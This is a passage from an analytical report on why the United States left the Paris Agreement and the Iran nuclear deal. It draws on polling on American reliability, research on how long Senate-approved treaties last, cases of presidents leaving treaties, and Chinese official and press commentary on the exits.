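The same Pew Research Center survey asked about Trump's plans to leave climate agreements and the Iran deal. A median of 76 percent opposed his border wall, and opposition to leaving climate agreements was similar. Leaving the Iran deal was less unpopular.

By spring 2026, the gap between confidence in Trump and favourable views of the United States had narrowed. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that a median of 23 percent across 36 countries had confidence in Trump, almost the same as in 2017, but only 37 percent had a favourable view of the United States, about 12 points lower than in 2017. The size of the drop is approximate because the two surveys covered somewhat different countries.

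Individuals' opinions of the United States also became more closely linked to their confidence in its president. Pew Research Center's *In Trump's second term, international views of U.S. are increasingly linked* reports the correlation between the two, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The median across 23 countries was 0.31 in 2017, 0.34 in 2024 and 0.55 in 2026. In Canada, the correlation rose from −0.10 in 2024 to 0.70 in 2026.

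The correlation can't distinguish between two explanations. People may have stopped treating Trump as an exception and decided that he represents the country, in which case the damage could outlast him. Or they may now judge the United States almost entirely by its current president, in which case a new one could repair its image quickly.

Older polls suggest a quick recovery. The table, based on figures from Wike and colleagues, shows the percentage of people who thought the United States took their country's interests into account at least a fair amount.

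| Country | 2007 (Bush) | 2009 (Obama) | 2018 (Trump) | 2021 (Biden) | 2026 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 27 | 54 | 19 | 51 | 23 |
| France | 11 | 34 | 18 | 31 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 42 | 27 | 38 | 26 |
| Canada | 14 | 32 | 18 | 34 | 18 |
| South Korea | 16 | 35 | 24 | 31 | 21 |

Opinion of the United States recovered within months of a new president taking office in 2009 and again in 2021, and it fell just as readily when Trump came to power. People in these countries seem to have a fairly accurate sense of how much American commitments can change from one president to the next.

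Pew also asked people whether the United States was a reliable partner to their country. This question is more closely related to promises, but Pew has figures for only three years.

| Country | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 62 | 83 | 31 |
| Canada | 68 | 83 | 35 |
| Germany | 72 | 83 | 39 |
| Australia | 63 | 79 | 37 |
| France | 65 | 62 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 72 | 82 | 49 |
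| South Korea | 58 | 83 | 57 |
| Japan | 76 | 76 | 59 |
| Israel | not asked | 83 | 87 |

Surprisingly, majorities in all 13 countries with figures for 2021 (first column) called the United States reliable, even though it had left both pacts and had only just rejoined one of them. Any lasting harm to public trust from the exits of Trump's first term should have been visible by then. Pew did not publish a comparable figure from that term, so nobody can say how far trust had fallen before it recovered.

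Trust in the United States collapsed later, and the exits were at most a small part of the reason. Pew interviewed people between February and May 2026, mostly after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, and found signs that opinion worsened in some countries as the war went on. Respondents also strongly disliked Trump's tariffs and his policy on Greenland. Canada and Australia, which were never parties to the Iran deal, lost about as much trust in the United States as Germany, which was a party.

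People judge reliability by their own interests. Israel's government, for example, had campaigned against the Iran deal, so many Israelis probably saw the American exit as a friend keeping its word. Trump had promised his own voters that he would leave the deal.

### Less trust, but not much less cooperation

The loss of public trust is large and well documented. In the 36 countries that Pew surveyed in 2026, about 50 percent called the United States unreliable and 47 percent reliable, according to Axios' *Trump's America gets global side-eye* (2026). Nobody has shown that leaving Paris or the Iran deal caused much of this loss. Governments also negotiate the agreements, and they may have a better or worse opinion of Washington than their voters do.

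There is much less evidence of lost cooperation. The other members stayed in the Paris Agreement, and European governments kept working with the United States on Iran. Schmidt's average effect, if it applies at all, would mean that partners joined about one fewer treaty in every thirteen. Even Iran signed another executive-only pledge with Trump in June 2026, which would count as restored cooperation in a simple tally of agreements.

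But the treaty count doesn't show the terms of each deal. A partner that distrusts a promise may, like Iran, still make a deal but demand benefits in advance, offer less or keep the means to back out. Neither the treaty data nor the polls would show this. These worse terms are probably most of the harm from the exits, and they are also the hardest part to measure, because negotiators rarely publish what they would have offered a country they trusted.

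## Was the legal form to blame, or party division, or one president?

A foreign government that wants to protect itself against another withdrawal needs to know why the United States left the two pacts. If the cause was their legal form, the government could insist on a Senate vote next time. If the cause was division between the parties, the government would need support from both of them, whatever the form. If the cause was Donald Trump, most of the risk should end when he leaves office.

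The withdrawals from the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal cannot show which of these explanations is right. The same Republican president made all three withdrawals, and each time he left a pact that a Democratic president had joined without a vote in Congress, so any one of the explanations would account for every exit. Distinguishing between them requires looking at other agreements, such as treaties that the Senate approved or promises that a different president abandoned.

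Party division also partly explains the legal form of both pacts. Obama did not submit either one to the Senate as a treaty, largely because Republicans would have blocked it.

### Do Senate-approved treaties last longer?

Scholars have long disagreed about which form of American promise is more reliable. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, argued that Article II treaties are the weaker form, because a president can leave them more easily and Congress may never pass the laws needed to carry them out. The political scientist Lisa Martin argued that treaties are more reliable. Winning two thirds of the Senate takes a lot of effort and favours, so a president who seeks a treaty probably means to keep it.

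Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, tested this by measuring how long agreements lasted. The data cover 7,966 agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012 and the State Department listed in its annual register, *Treaties in Force*. About 5 percent were Article II treaties. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped out of the register. About 20 percent of all the agreements had ended, after an average of 7.3 years.

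The method, survival analysis, comes from medicine, where researchers use it to study how long patients live. It can handle agreements that were still in force when the study stopped, even though nobody knows their full lifespan. The main quantity is the hazard, roughly the chance that an agreement still in force will end in a given year. Nyarko's model is:

hazard at age t = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk for an agreement of age t, x is the agreement's features, such as its legal form, and β is how strongly a feature raises or lowers the risk. Fuller versions of the model also included the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate.

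Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements in every version of the analysis. Among agreements made when the president had weak support in the Senate, a treaty's risk of ending in any year was about 27 percent of a comparable executive agreement's (β = −1.315, and e^(−1.315) ≈ 0.27). Among those made when support was strong, it was 31 percent.

In the working-paper version, Nyarko reports that a typical agreement made in 1982 had a 0.15 probability of ending by 2012 if it was a treaty and 0.5 if it was an executive agreement. These numbers appear to be cumulative hazards, meaning the yearly risks added together, rather than probabilities. Converting them to probabilities gives 1 − e^(−0.15) = 0.14 for the treaty and 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.39 for the executive agreement. The paper gives nearly the same figures, 0.14 and 0.4, elsewhere, so the safer summary is 14 percent against 40 percent,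 which is still a large gap.

But this gap is mostly between treaties and congressional-executive agreements. The register does not separate these from sole executive agreements, which make up a small share of the total. To test whether sole executive agreements explained the gap, Nyarko assumed they were the shortest-lived and left out the shortest-lived agreements, up to a tenth of the total, but the gap remained. This supports the finding about agreements that Congress authorised, but it does not show how long a promise lasts when it rests on the president alone. The register never included non-binding political commitments like the Iran deal, and the data stop three years before the Paris Agreement.

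### Agreements that were meant to be short

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that Nyarko had left out the most important fact about an agreement's lifespan, which is how long the parties wanted it to last. Many executive agreements have an end date. Under a 1954 law on food aid, for example, the United States made a long series of agreements to supply surplus crops to other countries. It concluded four with Taiwan in about a decade, changing the goods and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count such agreements as repeated failures, although the cooperation never stopped.

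A short term can even make a promise easier to keep. The 1962 coffee agreement set export quotas for each producing country. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers wanted room for the growth they expected. They could all accept fixed quotas for a few years because they knew they would bargain again, as they did in 1968, 1976 and 1983.

Koremenos also looked at the 76 agreements with American participation in a random sample from the UN's treaty collection. The executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions, such as crop prices, and to have an end date. Nyarko has a partial answer, since a government that distrusts its partner may ask for a short agreement, which would make the end date itself a sign of unreliability. But this seems unlikely to explain many food aid agreements.

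Another problem is that the register does not record why an agreement ended. Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, points out that the United States may have left, the other side may have left, or both may have replaced the agreement with a better one. A partner can learn much about American reliability only from an American exit. The register also keeps agreements that a party has violated or that everyone has forgotten, which Swaine calls "zombie pacts."

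### The selection effect

Even perfect data on exits would not by themselves show whether Senate approval makes agreements last longer, because presidents do not choose at random which agreements to send to the Senate. They tend to send those that can win two thirds of the vote, and an agreement with that much support would probably last a long time in any form. This selection effect makes it misleading to compare agreements sent to the Senate with the rest.

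A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a country makes 100 agreements, and their legal form has no effect on how long they last. Twenty have bipartisan support, and one in ten of those ends early. Only one party supports the other 80, and half of those end early. The president sends ten of the bipartisan agreements to the Senate as treaties and makes the other 90 as executive agreements. One of the ten treaties ends early, or 10 percent. Among the executive agreements, one of the ten bipartisan ones and 40 of the other 80 end early, for a total of 41 out of 90, or 46 percent. Someone comparing only the legal forms would conclude that Senate approval cut the risk of an early end by more than three-quarters.

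Nyarko's controls can't remove this selection effect, because they account for an agreement's subject and the president's general strength in the Senate, but not for how many senators in each party liked that agreement. Comparing periods of weak and strong Senate support does not help much either. Nyarko takes the difference as tentative support for Martin's theory, since a treaty is harder to pass when votes are scarce and is therefore a stronger signal. But a president short of votes would also send the Senate only the most widely supported agreements, so selection would produce the same pattern.

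If partners valued the Senate's approval as a signal, one would expect them to ask for it. Swaine found little sign of such requests in three cases that scholars cite as examples. American senators, not the Soviet Union, insisted that the SALT II arms agreement of 1979 be a treaty. In 2002 Russia wanted binding cuts in nuclear weapons instead of parallel pledges, but the demand for a treaty again came from senators. Only the Philippines asked for a Senate vote, over American military bases, and the American government resisted.

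Another detail suggests that the two-thirds vote is not what makes treaties last. According to Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, “Giving the Treaty a Purpose”*, agreements that the president negotiates and Congress then approves by ordinary majorities may last about as long as treaties. The shorter-lived agreements are mostly those that presidents make under a permission Congress gave in advance, sometimes decades earlier. If that is right, durability depends on legislators voting for the particular agreement, and that vote also tests how much support the agreement has.

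### Presidents who left treaties the Senate had approved

Presidents have left several important agreements that the Senate had approved, which suggests that Senate approval does little to protect an agreement. The table compares some of the best-known of these withdrawals with those from Paris and the Iran deal.

| Agreement | Senate consent? | Made under | President who left | Time in force for the US |
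|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence treaty with Taiwan | Yes | Eisenhower (Republican) | Carter (Democrat) | About 25 years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Yes | Nixon (Republican) | George W. Bush (Republican) | About 30 years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Yes | Reagan (Republican) | Trump (Republican) | 31 years |
| Open Skies Treaty | Yes | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | Trump | About 19 years |
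| UN climate convention | Yes | George H. W. Bush | Trump | About 33 years, when the exit takes effect |
| Iran nuclear deal | No | Obama (Democrat) | Trump | 2 years and 4 months of sanctions relief |
| Paris Agreement, first time | No | Obama | Trump | 4 years |
| Paris Agreement, second time | No | Biden (Democrat) | Trump | About 5 years |

In 1972 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to approve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. George W. Bush wanted to build such defences, and in December 2001 he gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. He did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty.

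The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, and 93 senators had voted for it. Trump left it in August 2019, saying Russia had deployed a missile that the treaty prohibited. The Obama administration had first accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, so this exit is weaker evidence about American reliability than the others. Trump also accused Russia of breaking the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. He left it in November 2020 despite the law requiring advance notice to Congress, which his Justice Department had rejected.

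Bradley, a law professor interviewed in *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026), said that presidents had made almost all American treaty withdrawals of the past 50 years on their own. Senate consent therefore offers little legal protection against withdrawal.

The treaties in the table lasted much longer than the executive pacts. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a pact made in 2015 could have lasted at most three years by 2018. But the United States withdrew from both Paris and the Iran deal after the first change of party in the White House, while the treaties all survived several such changes.

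Republican presidents had made all the treaties that Bush and Trump left, so those exits were not one party reversing the other's work. The Republican Party, or at least its presidents, had changed its mind about arms control and climate policy since the Senate voted on the treaties.

### Leaving the climate convention

The climate convention is the most useful of these cases because the same president treated two agreements on the same subject differently. In his first term, Trump left the Paris Agreement but stayed in the convention. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* reports that his administration took a constructive part in the convention's meetings.

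In February 2025 Trump ordered the State Department to review every international organisation and treaty to which the United States belonged. The resulting memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), listed 66 bodies for the United States to leave, including the UN climate convention.

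For seven weeks it was unclear whether the United States would legally leave. The memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies so narrowly that the country might have boycotted the convention while remaining a member. A White House official told Schonhardt in January that the State Department was preparing a formal notice. The United Nations recorded that notice on 27 February 2026, which started the one-year countdown. No country had left the convention before. When George H. W. Bush ratified it, he noted with some pride that the United States was the first industrialised nation to do so (Bush (1992), in *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification*).

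The decision changed little in practice. The United States had already stopped attending the annual meetings, failed to report its emissions and indicated that it would stop paying its roughly 22 percent share of the convention's core budget, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The first Trump administration had shown that a president could abandon American climate targets without leaving the convention.

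No one who could have stopped the US exit from the UN climate convention tried very hard to do so. Schonhardt reports that most Republicans in Congress showed little concern about the plan. A state such as California could try to sue, but it would struggle to prove that leaving caused it a particular harm, because the convention contains no specific duty to cut emissions. Harold Koh, the former State Department legal adviser, argues that leaving an agreement should require the same kind of approval as joining it. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, call this "mirror image rule" compelling but untested, and expect the withdrawal to stand.

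Trump may have stayed in the convention during his first term because staying had almost no downside for him. This explanation is simpler than crediting the Senate's consent. Koremenos similarly argues that the United States may accept some human rights treaties with no end date because they require so little of it. When Trump later decided to leave the convention, the Senate's 1992 vote did not delay him.

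### Could a later president go back?

The Senate's 1992 vote may still make it easier to return to the convention. Jean Galbraith, a law professor, argues that the Senate's consent remains in effect, so a future president could send the UN a new instrument of ratification without another Senate vote. The country would be back in the convention 90 days later and could rejoin Paris 30 days after that. Nevitt and Patel agree, pointing out that the Senate's resolution did not limit consent to one uninterrupted period of membership. They calculate that the United States could be in both agreements within 120 days of a new president taking office in 2029.

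Another argument concerns fairness between presidents. According to a Lawfare article on the Open Skies Treaty, if presidents can withdraw from treaties on their own but cannot rejoin them the same way, a single president can undo a decision that required a two-thirds vote of the Senate.

Other experts are less sure. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia, told Carbon Brief that no court had tested the theory. Joanna Depledge of the University of Cambridge thought there was "no way back now" because the Senate would have to vote again. In *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?*, Rademaker (2021) judged some of the proposed routes back into that treaty legally unsupportable and the others impractical, and Biden never tried any of them.

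Hathaway cites US membership in the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, as precedents. The United States left both, and later presidents rejoined them without a new vote. The precedents are close but not exact, because Congress had approved both memberships by ordinary majorities, not as Article II treaties. The Lawfare article reports no known case of the United States rejoining a treaty.

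Galbraith's side seems to have the better legal argument, and courts would probably be as reluctant to block a return as they were to block an exit. But if this view is right, consent allows any president to bring the country back in without stopping the next one from taking it out again.

### Executive agreements that lasted

The legal form also fails as an explanation because some executive agreements have lasted for decades, even with a hostile partner. In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the "hotline", a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. In 1972, after a series of collisions and near misses, they agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave when they met at sea. The Senate did not vote on either agreement as a treaty, and both lasted for more than fifty years, through every change of party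 in the White House and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

Neither agreement required much of anyone. Each side benefited from it every day, and no important group in American politics wanted to leave. (The US-China communiqués of the 1970s and 1980s also had no Senate vote.) The hotline is a weak guide to whether a more demanding promise would last, but it shows that executive form does not by itself make an agreement short-lived.

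SALT II is a better test because it limited weapons that many Americans wanted to build. The Senate never approved it. Ronald Reagan called it fatally flawed in his 1980 campaign, but as president he mostly kept to its limits until 1986, as long as the Soviet Union did the same. He apparently thought the limits restrained the Soviet Union too and that dropping them would hurt the United States, a view Trump did not take of the Iran deal.

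### How party division shortens promises

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argues in *Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* that when the two parties want very different things, policy swings further with each election and a president has less hope of winning votes from the other side. Presidents then turn to promises they can make alone, which their opponents have never endorsed and can easily undo. Rachel Myrick similarly argues that extreme partisanship makes it harder for democracies in general to keep a steady foreign policy and be reliable allies. In a survey experiment in Britain, she found that reminding people of American polarisation gave them a more negative view of Britain's relations with the United States.

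Senate votes on nuclear arms treaties are one sign that agreement between the parties has weakened. In 1992 the Senate approved START I, which cut American and Soviet long-range weapons, by 93 to 6, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992). In 2010 it approved the successor treaty, New START, by 71 to 26, with most Republicans voting against it.

The change on climate policy was greater. In 1992 Senator Mitch McConnell praised the climate convention and called Bush "farsighted", according to the U.S. Senate record. The Senate approved the convention without opposition. In May 2017 McConnell and 21 other Republican senators urged Trump to leave the Paris Agreement. In January 2026, as the second exit took effect, Senator John Barrasso and 23 Republican colleagues introduced a bill to stop a later Democratic president from rejoining without a two-thirds Senate vote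 (DiGiacomo-Rapp (2026), in *GOP bill would require Senate approval for climate deals*).

The parties were just as sharply divided over Iran. In 2015, all 54 Republican senators and four Democrats voted to advance the resolution against the deal, and no House Republican voted to approve the deal.

This evidence fits Paris and the Iran deal very well, but it fits other exits less well. A Republican president signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and another withdrew from it. Polarisation also affects some subjects more than others. In 2020, when the parties agreed on very little, large majorities of both approved Trump's trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, and Biden kept it. A foreign government therefore needs to know how much the parties disagree about the subject of its own agreement.

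### Would another Republican have left?

The previous Republican president's record gives some indication of what a different Republican might have done after winning in 2016. George W. Bush abandoned the Kyoto Protocol within months of taking office in 2001 and later told the UN that the United States would not join the International Criminal Court, although Bill Clinton had signed both agreements. But Bush stayed in the UN climate convention. A conventional Republican elected in 2016 would very probably have repealed Obama's climate rules and dropped his emissions target, but might not have formally left the Paris Agreement, since Trump's secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, and several large oil companies wanted to stay in.

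The United States would more likely than not have left the Iran deal under most of the other Republican candidates in 2016. Senator Ted Cruz, the runner-up for the nomination, promised to tear it up on his first day. Others were more cautious, including Governor John Kasich of Ohio, who disliked the deal but preferred to wait and see whether Iran cheated. A president like Kasich might have spent years pressing European governments to tighten the terms, but renewing the sanctions waivers every few months would have become steadily harder to defend with almost the whole party opposed to the deal.

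Trump himself seems to matter more in his second term. No earlier Republican president tried to leave the climate convention, and neither did he in his first four years. Probably few other politicians would have ordered an exit from 66 bodies in a single document. He also broke his own promises. In 2025 he put tariffs on Mexico and Canada despite the trade agreement he had made with them. Three weeks after signing the memorandum of June 2026, he declared the ceasefire with Iran over, blaming Iranian attacks, perhaps with reason. Party division can't explain either case, because neither involved a new president or a pact made by the other party.

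On balance, party division best explains why the United States abandoned its promises under the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal. Trump's personality probably accounts for how abrupt and complete some of the exits were, and for much of what followed in 2025 and 2026. The legal form let the United States join both pacts without Republican support, which is why they were so vulnerable when a Republican won the presidency.

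### What a Senate vote is worth

*Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we'll always have Paris*, a commentary from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says the two-thirds rule is meant to show "a broad national consensus". The institute is arguing against joining Paris without a vote, but the phrase also fairly describes what a foreign partner gets from Senate approval. Neither party has held two thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so a treaty that passes must have substantial support in both. A partner can therefore take Senate approval as a sign that the promise is less likely than most to become a target at the next change of party.

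The result of the test can go out of date. The Senate approved the climate convention unanimously in 1992, but by 2026 hardly any Republican in Congress would defend it. A partner also learns less from a unanimous vote for a treaty that demands little than from a narrower vote for one that demands a lot, because senators have no reason to oppose something that requires nothing of them.

If other countries had insisted on a treaty, which would have needed the votes of 67 senators, there would have been no American promise under Paris or the Iran deal. A partner that can't get a treaty can still look for evidence of support from both parties, such as whether members of both have voted for money or laws that the promise depends on, or whether leading figures in the opposition have defended it in public. Republicans had signaled their opposition to Paris and the Iran deal before either agreement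 took effect.

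## How has Beijing read the American record?

China's leaders do not publish their private assessments of the United States, so outsiders have to infer them from what officials, newspapers and scholars say in public. Since 2017, many of these commentators have discussed the American exits from the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal. They broadly agree that the exits hurt American credibility but agree less about the cause, and few blame the legal form of the two pacts.

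### Polite in 2017, angry in 2020

Michael Swaine, in *Chinese Attitudes toward the U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Climate Accords*, surveyed Chinese reactions in the summer of 2017, shortly after Trump announced the first exit. (A different Swaine wrote about "zombie pacts".) Michael Swaine separated newspaper commentary and scholars' remarks from "authoritative" sources, such as Xi Jinping's speeches and Foreign Ministry statements, which are the only ones that commit the government.

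In April 2016 the Chinese government called climate work "a pillar of the China-U.S. bilateral relationship." When Trump abandoned that work, Chinese officials avoided criticising him directly. They repeated that no country could stand aside from climate change and that China would carry out the Paris Agreement whatever others did. Swaine found at most one official statement that implied the United States was being irresponsible. He expected this caution to last as long as Xi was trying to stay on good terms with Trump.

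In October 2020, after more than two years of trade war and months of mutual blame over the pandemic, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a long critique, the *Report on US Damage to Global Environmental Governance*. The report said Trump had "reneged" on Obama's 2025 emissions target and refused to pay the remaining $2 billion of the American pledge to the Green Climate Fund. It also accused the United States of picking and choosing among international rules.

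One of the ministry's weaker charges was that by 2018 the United States had cut emissions by only 10.2 percent from 2005 levels, though it had promised a 17 percent cut by 2020. But 2020 was not over, and the pandemic soon pushed the cut past 17 percent.

Trump had announced the Paris exit three years earlier, so the ministry had learned nothing new about American promises. Relations had worsened, and officials no longer had much reason to be polite. The ministry responded mildly to the second exit in January 2025, when Trump had just returned to office and both governments were again hoping for better relations. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, expressed concern and said that no country could "remain unaffected or solve the problem on its own."

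Official statements are therefore good evidence of the position China will defend in public, but not of how far its leaders trust Washington, because their tone depends so much on what Beijing wants from the relationship at the time.

### Who China blamed for snapback

Chinese officials were much blunter about the Iran deal in 2025, when Britain, France and Germany were preparing to restore UN sanctions. China's ambassador to the UN set out the government's case in Fu (2025), in *Letter dated 19 August 2025 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The argument runs as follows:

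1. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which made the deal part of the resolution and "legally binding".
2. The United States left in 2018 and restored its sanctions, so Iran lost the economic benefits it had been promised.
3. This forced Iran to reduce its own compliance.
4. Punishing Iran without first dealing with the American "non-performance" would therefore be unfair.

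China also objected to the procedure, arguing that a complaint had to go through the whole dispute process in the commission of the deal's parties, which could not work properly after the United States withdrew.

China's claim that the Iran deal was legally binding matters most, because the Obama and Trump administrations both denied it. In China's view, the United States violated a legal obligation, and the lack of signatures and a Senate vote did not excuse this.

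China kept to this position. In September 2025, after the Security Council failed to adopt a Chinese and Russian draft that would have allowed more time for talks, Guo called the American withdrawal the "root cause" of the situation, according to CGTN (2025), the international arm of Chinese state television. China's delegate told the Council that American pressure had left Iran "with no choice but to scale back its compliance", according to the United Nations. China, Iran and Russia again called the European move "legally and procedurally flawed" in their joint *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (United Nations, 2025). By March 2026, Fu was blaming the crisis on both the American withdrawal and American and Israeli attacks during negotiations, according to Zhang's *Security Council divided over sanctions* (2026).

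This is stronger evidence than a spokesman's remark, since the government put a detailed legal argument in writing and repeated it for months. But China buys Iranian oil and American sanctions threaten its companies, so it had good reason to blame Washington whatever its leaders privately thought. Fu also described Iran's breaches as forced, which is hard to reconcile with Iran's expansion of its programme in 2021, when Biden wanted to restore the deal.

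### What the newspapers said

State media have been more willing than diplomats to say that an American promise may end when a president leaves office. On 9 May 2018, the day after Trump left the Iran deal, Huanqiu's *What America Won't Do after Withdrawing from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) noted that the UN had recognised the agreement, "and yet, after America elected a new president, the deal was off." Huanqiu is the Chinese-language edition of the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid in the Communist Party's main newspaper group.

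The editorial called the United States "a highly uncertain superpower" and predicted that North Korea would now be less confident about signing anything with it. It also observed that the European signatories could not restrain Washington even though they were American allies. It attributed the withdrawal to American domestic politics and Trump's dislike of Iran, and did not mention that Congress had never approved the deal.

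A 2017 Global Times editorial on Paris, which Swaine quotes, argued that Trump did not care about anything that would not affect his supporters at home, so China "should not expect to sway Trump with words or persuasion." That October, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that the party does not own, linked the Paris and Iran agreements. Its editorial *China working to preserve agreements* (2017) said Trump was hostile to both because he wanted to "bulldoze the legacy" of Obama.

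China Daily's *Climate pact withdrawal breaks trust in US* (2025), the state-run newspaper's editorial on the second Paris exit, argued that leaving the agreement cast doubt on many other American commitments, including money for poorer countries. It ended with Guo's mild official line. The government could thus sound conciliatory while its newspaper said that Washington had broken trust.

China Daily and CGTN write mainly for foreigners, and criticizing American reliability helps China present itself as the steadier partner. Huanqiu writes for a domestic audience, so its editorials are better evidence of what the party is content for Chinese readers to believe. None of these outlets' editorials shows what the leadership really thinks or what Xi would assume in a negotiation.

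Chinese commentary on the US exits from Paris changed between 2017 and 2026, and that change is harder to dismiss as propaganda. In 2017 Swaine found no Chinese source claiming that the exit would benefit Beijing, and several sources insisted that China could not replace the United States. In January 2026 Wang Can, an environmental scholar at Tsinghua University, told CGTN (2026) that the second exit gave China room to strengthen its role and expand its influence. Liu Weidong of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said the United States had gone from providing global public goods to being "a source of uncertainty."

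Polling adds little evidence on this question. In 2016, in one of its last surveys in mainland China, the Pew Research Center found that half of respondents had a favourable view of the United States, while 52 percent thought it was trying to stop China from becoming an equal power. Pew asked these questions before either withdrawal, and neither was about promises. Later Chinese polls would not provide an independent check on the official position, because respondents get most of their foreign news from state media and may hesitate to contradict it to a stranger. Public opinion also constrains Chinese leaders less than it does elected ones.

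### An explanation based on cost and control

The most developed recent Chinese account of the exits appeared in Huanqiu in late January 2026, after Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies. Xie Yi, a professor at Beijing Forestry University, and Jia Weilie, a researcher at an institute in Budapest, argued that the bodies the United States stays in are more revealing than the ones it leaves.

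They pointed out that the United States remained in the convention on trade in endangered species (CITES) and in conventions on the ozone layer and wetlands. Their rules are settled and mostly technical, the United States has long experience of using them, and complying places little burden on it. CITES also gives it some power over other countries' trade, because members decide which species to restrict and review one another's compliance.

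The climate convention, the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization are different, in their view. These call for continuing spending and touch sensitive domestic interests, and Washington cannot dictate the rules. So Xie and Jia expect the United States to:

- keep control of technical treaties in which it has an advantage;
- disrupt bodies in which it has some influence but developing countries might act together;
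- leave bodies that it can no longer steer.

They added that it sometimes stays in a body without paying its dues, while keeping its vote.

This account explains exits by interest and leaves out legal form, which is reasonable for these examples. The Senate had consented to the climate convention, which Trump left, but also to CITES and the conventions on ozone and wetlands, which he stayed in, so a Senate vote can't explain the difference. If Xie and Jia are right, a partner should ask how much a promise burdens the United States and how much influence it gives in return, and should not expect the promise to be much more secure as a treaty.

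Their account does not explain the timing well, however. Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2021, and Trump ordered a second exit on 20 January 2025. On both days the party in power and its idea of the national interest changed, but the agreement's costs and benefits to the United States did not. Xie and Jia also overstate how binding the climate agreements are, since each country sets its own Paris target and may legally miss it. They mention American polarisation only near the end, as something that will complicate Washington's calculations.

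Other Chinese experts also start from interests. Diao Daming of Renmin University told CGTN that the United States increasingly saw providing global public goods as contrary to its own interests. Wang Can emphasised Trump's beliefs about climate science and the money he had received from the oil and gas industry. Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Global Multilateral Cooperation Stays Strong Despite U.S. Exits*, published in the science ministry's official newspaper, put the 66 withdrawals in a series with Trump's earlier exits from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and UNESCO. They included the missile treaty even though the Senate had approved it, because their point was the pattern of leaving.

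### Who mentions Congress?

Few Chinese commentators discuss the Senate or executive agreements, but two who did so in 2017 worked at institutes close to the government. One of them, Wang Ruibin, was at the China Institute of International Studies, the Foreign Ministry's think tank. In *The Nature and Impact of the Trump Administration's Withdrawal*, he wrote that Obama had "bypassed the legislature" to join Paris, which "enabled Trump to easily scrap it in the same way." His main point was right, though he called the executive agreement an executive order.

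Wang Ruibin also concluded that a change of government in Washington had exposed the "fragility" of the diplomatic model behind the Paris Agreement, in which China and the United States first settled their differences and then brought other countries along. He still wanted new talks with the Trump administration, partly on oil and gas, where the administration's interests lay.

In March 2017, before Trump's announcement, Chai Qimin, of a government climate research centre, told Dialogue Earth that the Paris Agreement's targets and weak legal force reflected how hard it would have been to get a treaty through Congress (*What would a US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement mean for China?*, 2017). Other countries had thus already accepted a weaker agreement to suit American politics. If the United States left anyway, Chai said, it would be a huge blow to their confidence.

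More Chinese scholars have discussed party division. In *U.S. withdrawal from the Paris Agreement*, Zhang Haibin and colleagues (2017) listed it as one of five causes, along with the fossil fuel lobby, Trump's doubts about climate change, his "America First" outlook and his personal hostility to Obama. They concluded that the exit had more to do with domestic politics and Trump's preferences than with any burden the agreement imposed. In a January 2026 commentary for a Chinese diplomacy website, Yasiru Ranaraja also tied the second exit to the divide between Democrats and Republicans.

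Zhang and his co-authors also estimated what the broken promise might cost China. They used an economic model in which the world has a fixed amount of carbon left to emit, so when one country cuts less, the rest must cut more. They assumed that American emissions in 2025 would be between 0 and 20 percent below 2005 levels, instead of meeting Obama's target. If the world still held warming to 2°C, China's economy would lose an extra $22 billion to $71 billion in 2030. If countries instead only met their existing targets, the loss would be about $5 billion to $20 billion.

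They advised China to keep its existing promises but not add to them, and to form a group including the EU, India, Brazil and South Africa to replace its partnership with the United States. They also advised it to keep working with American states and cities. By late 2018 Zhang and three co-authors thought the world was gradually adapting to climate diplomacy without leadership from the US federal government.

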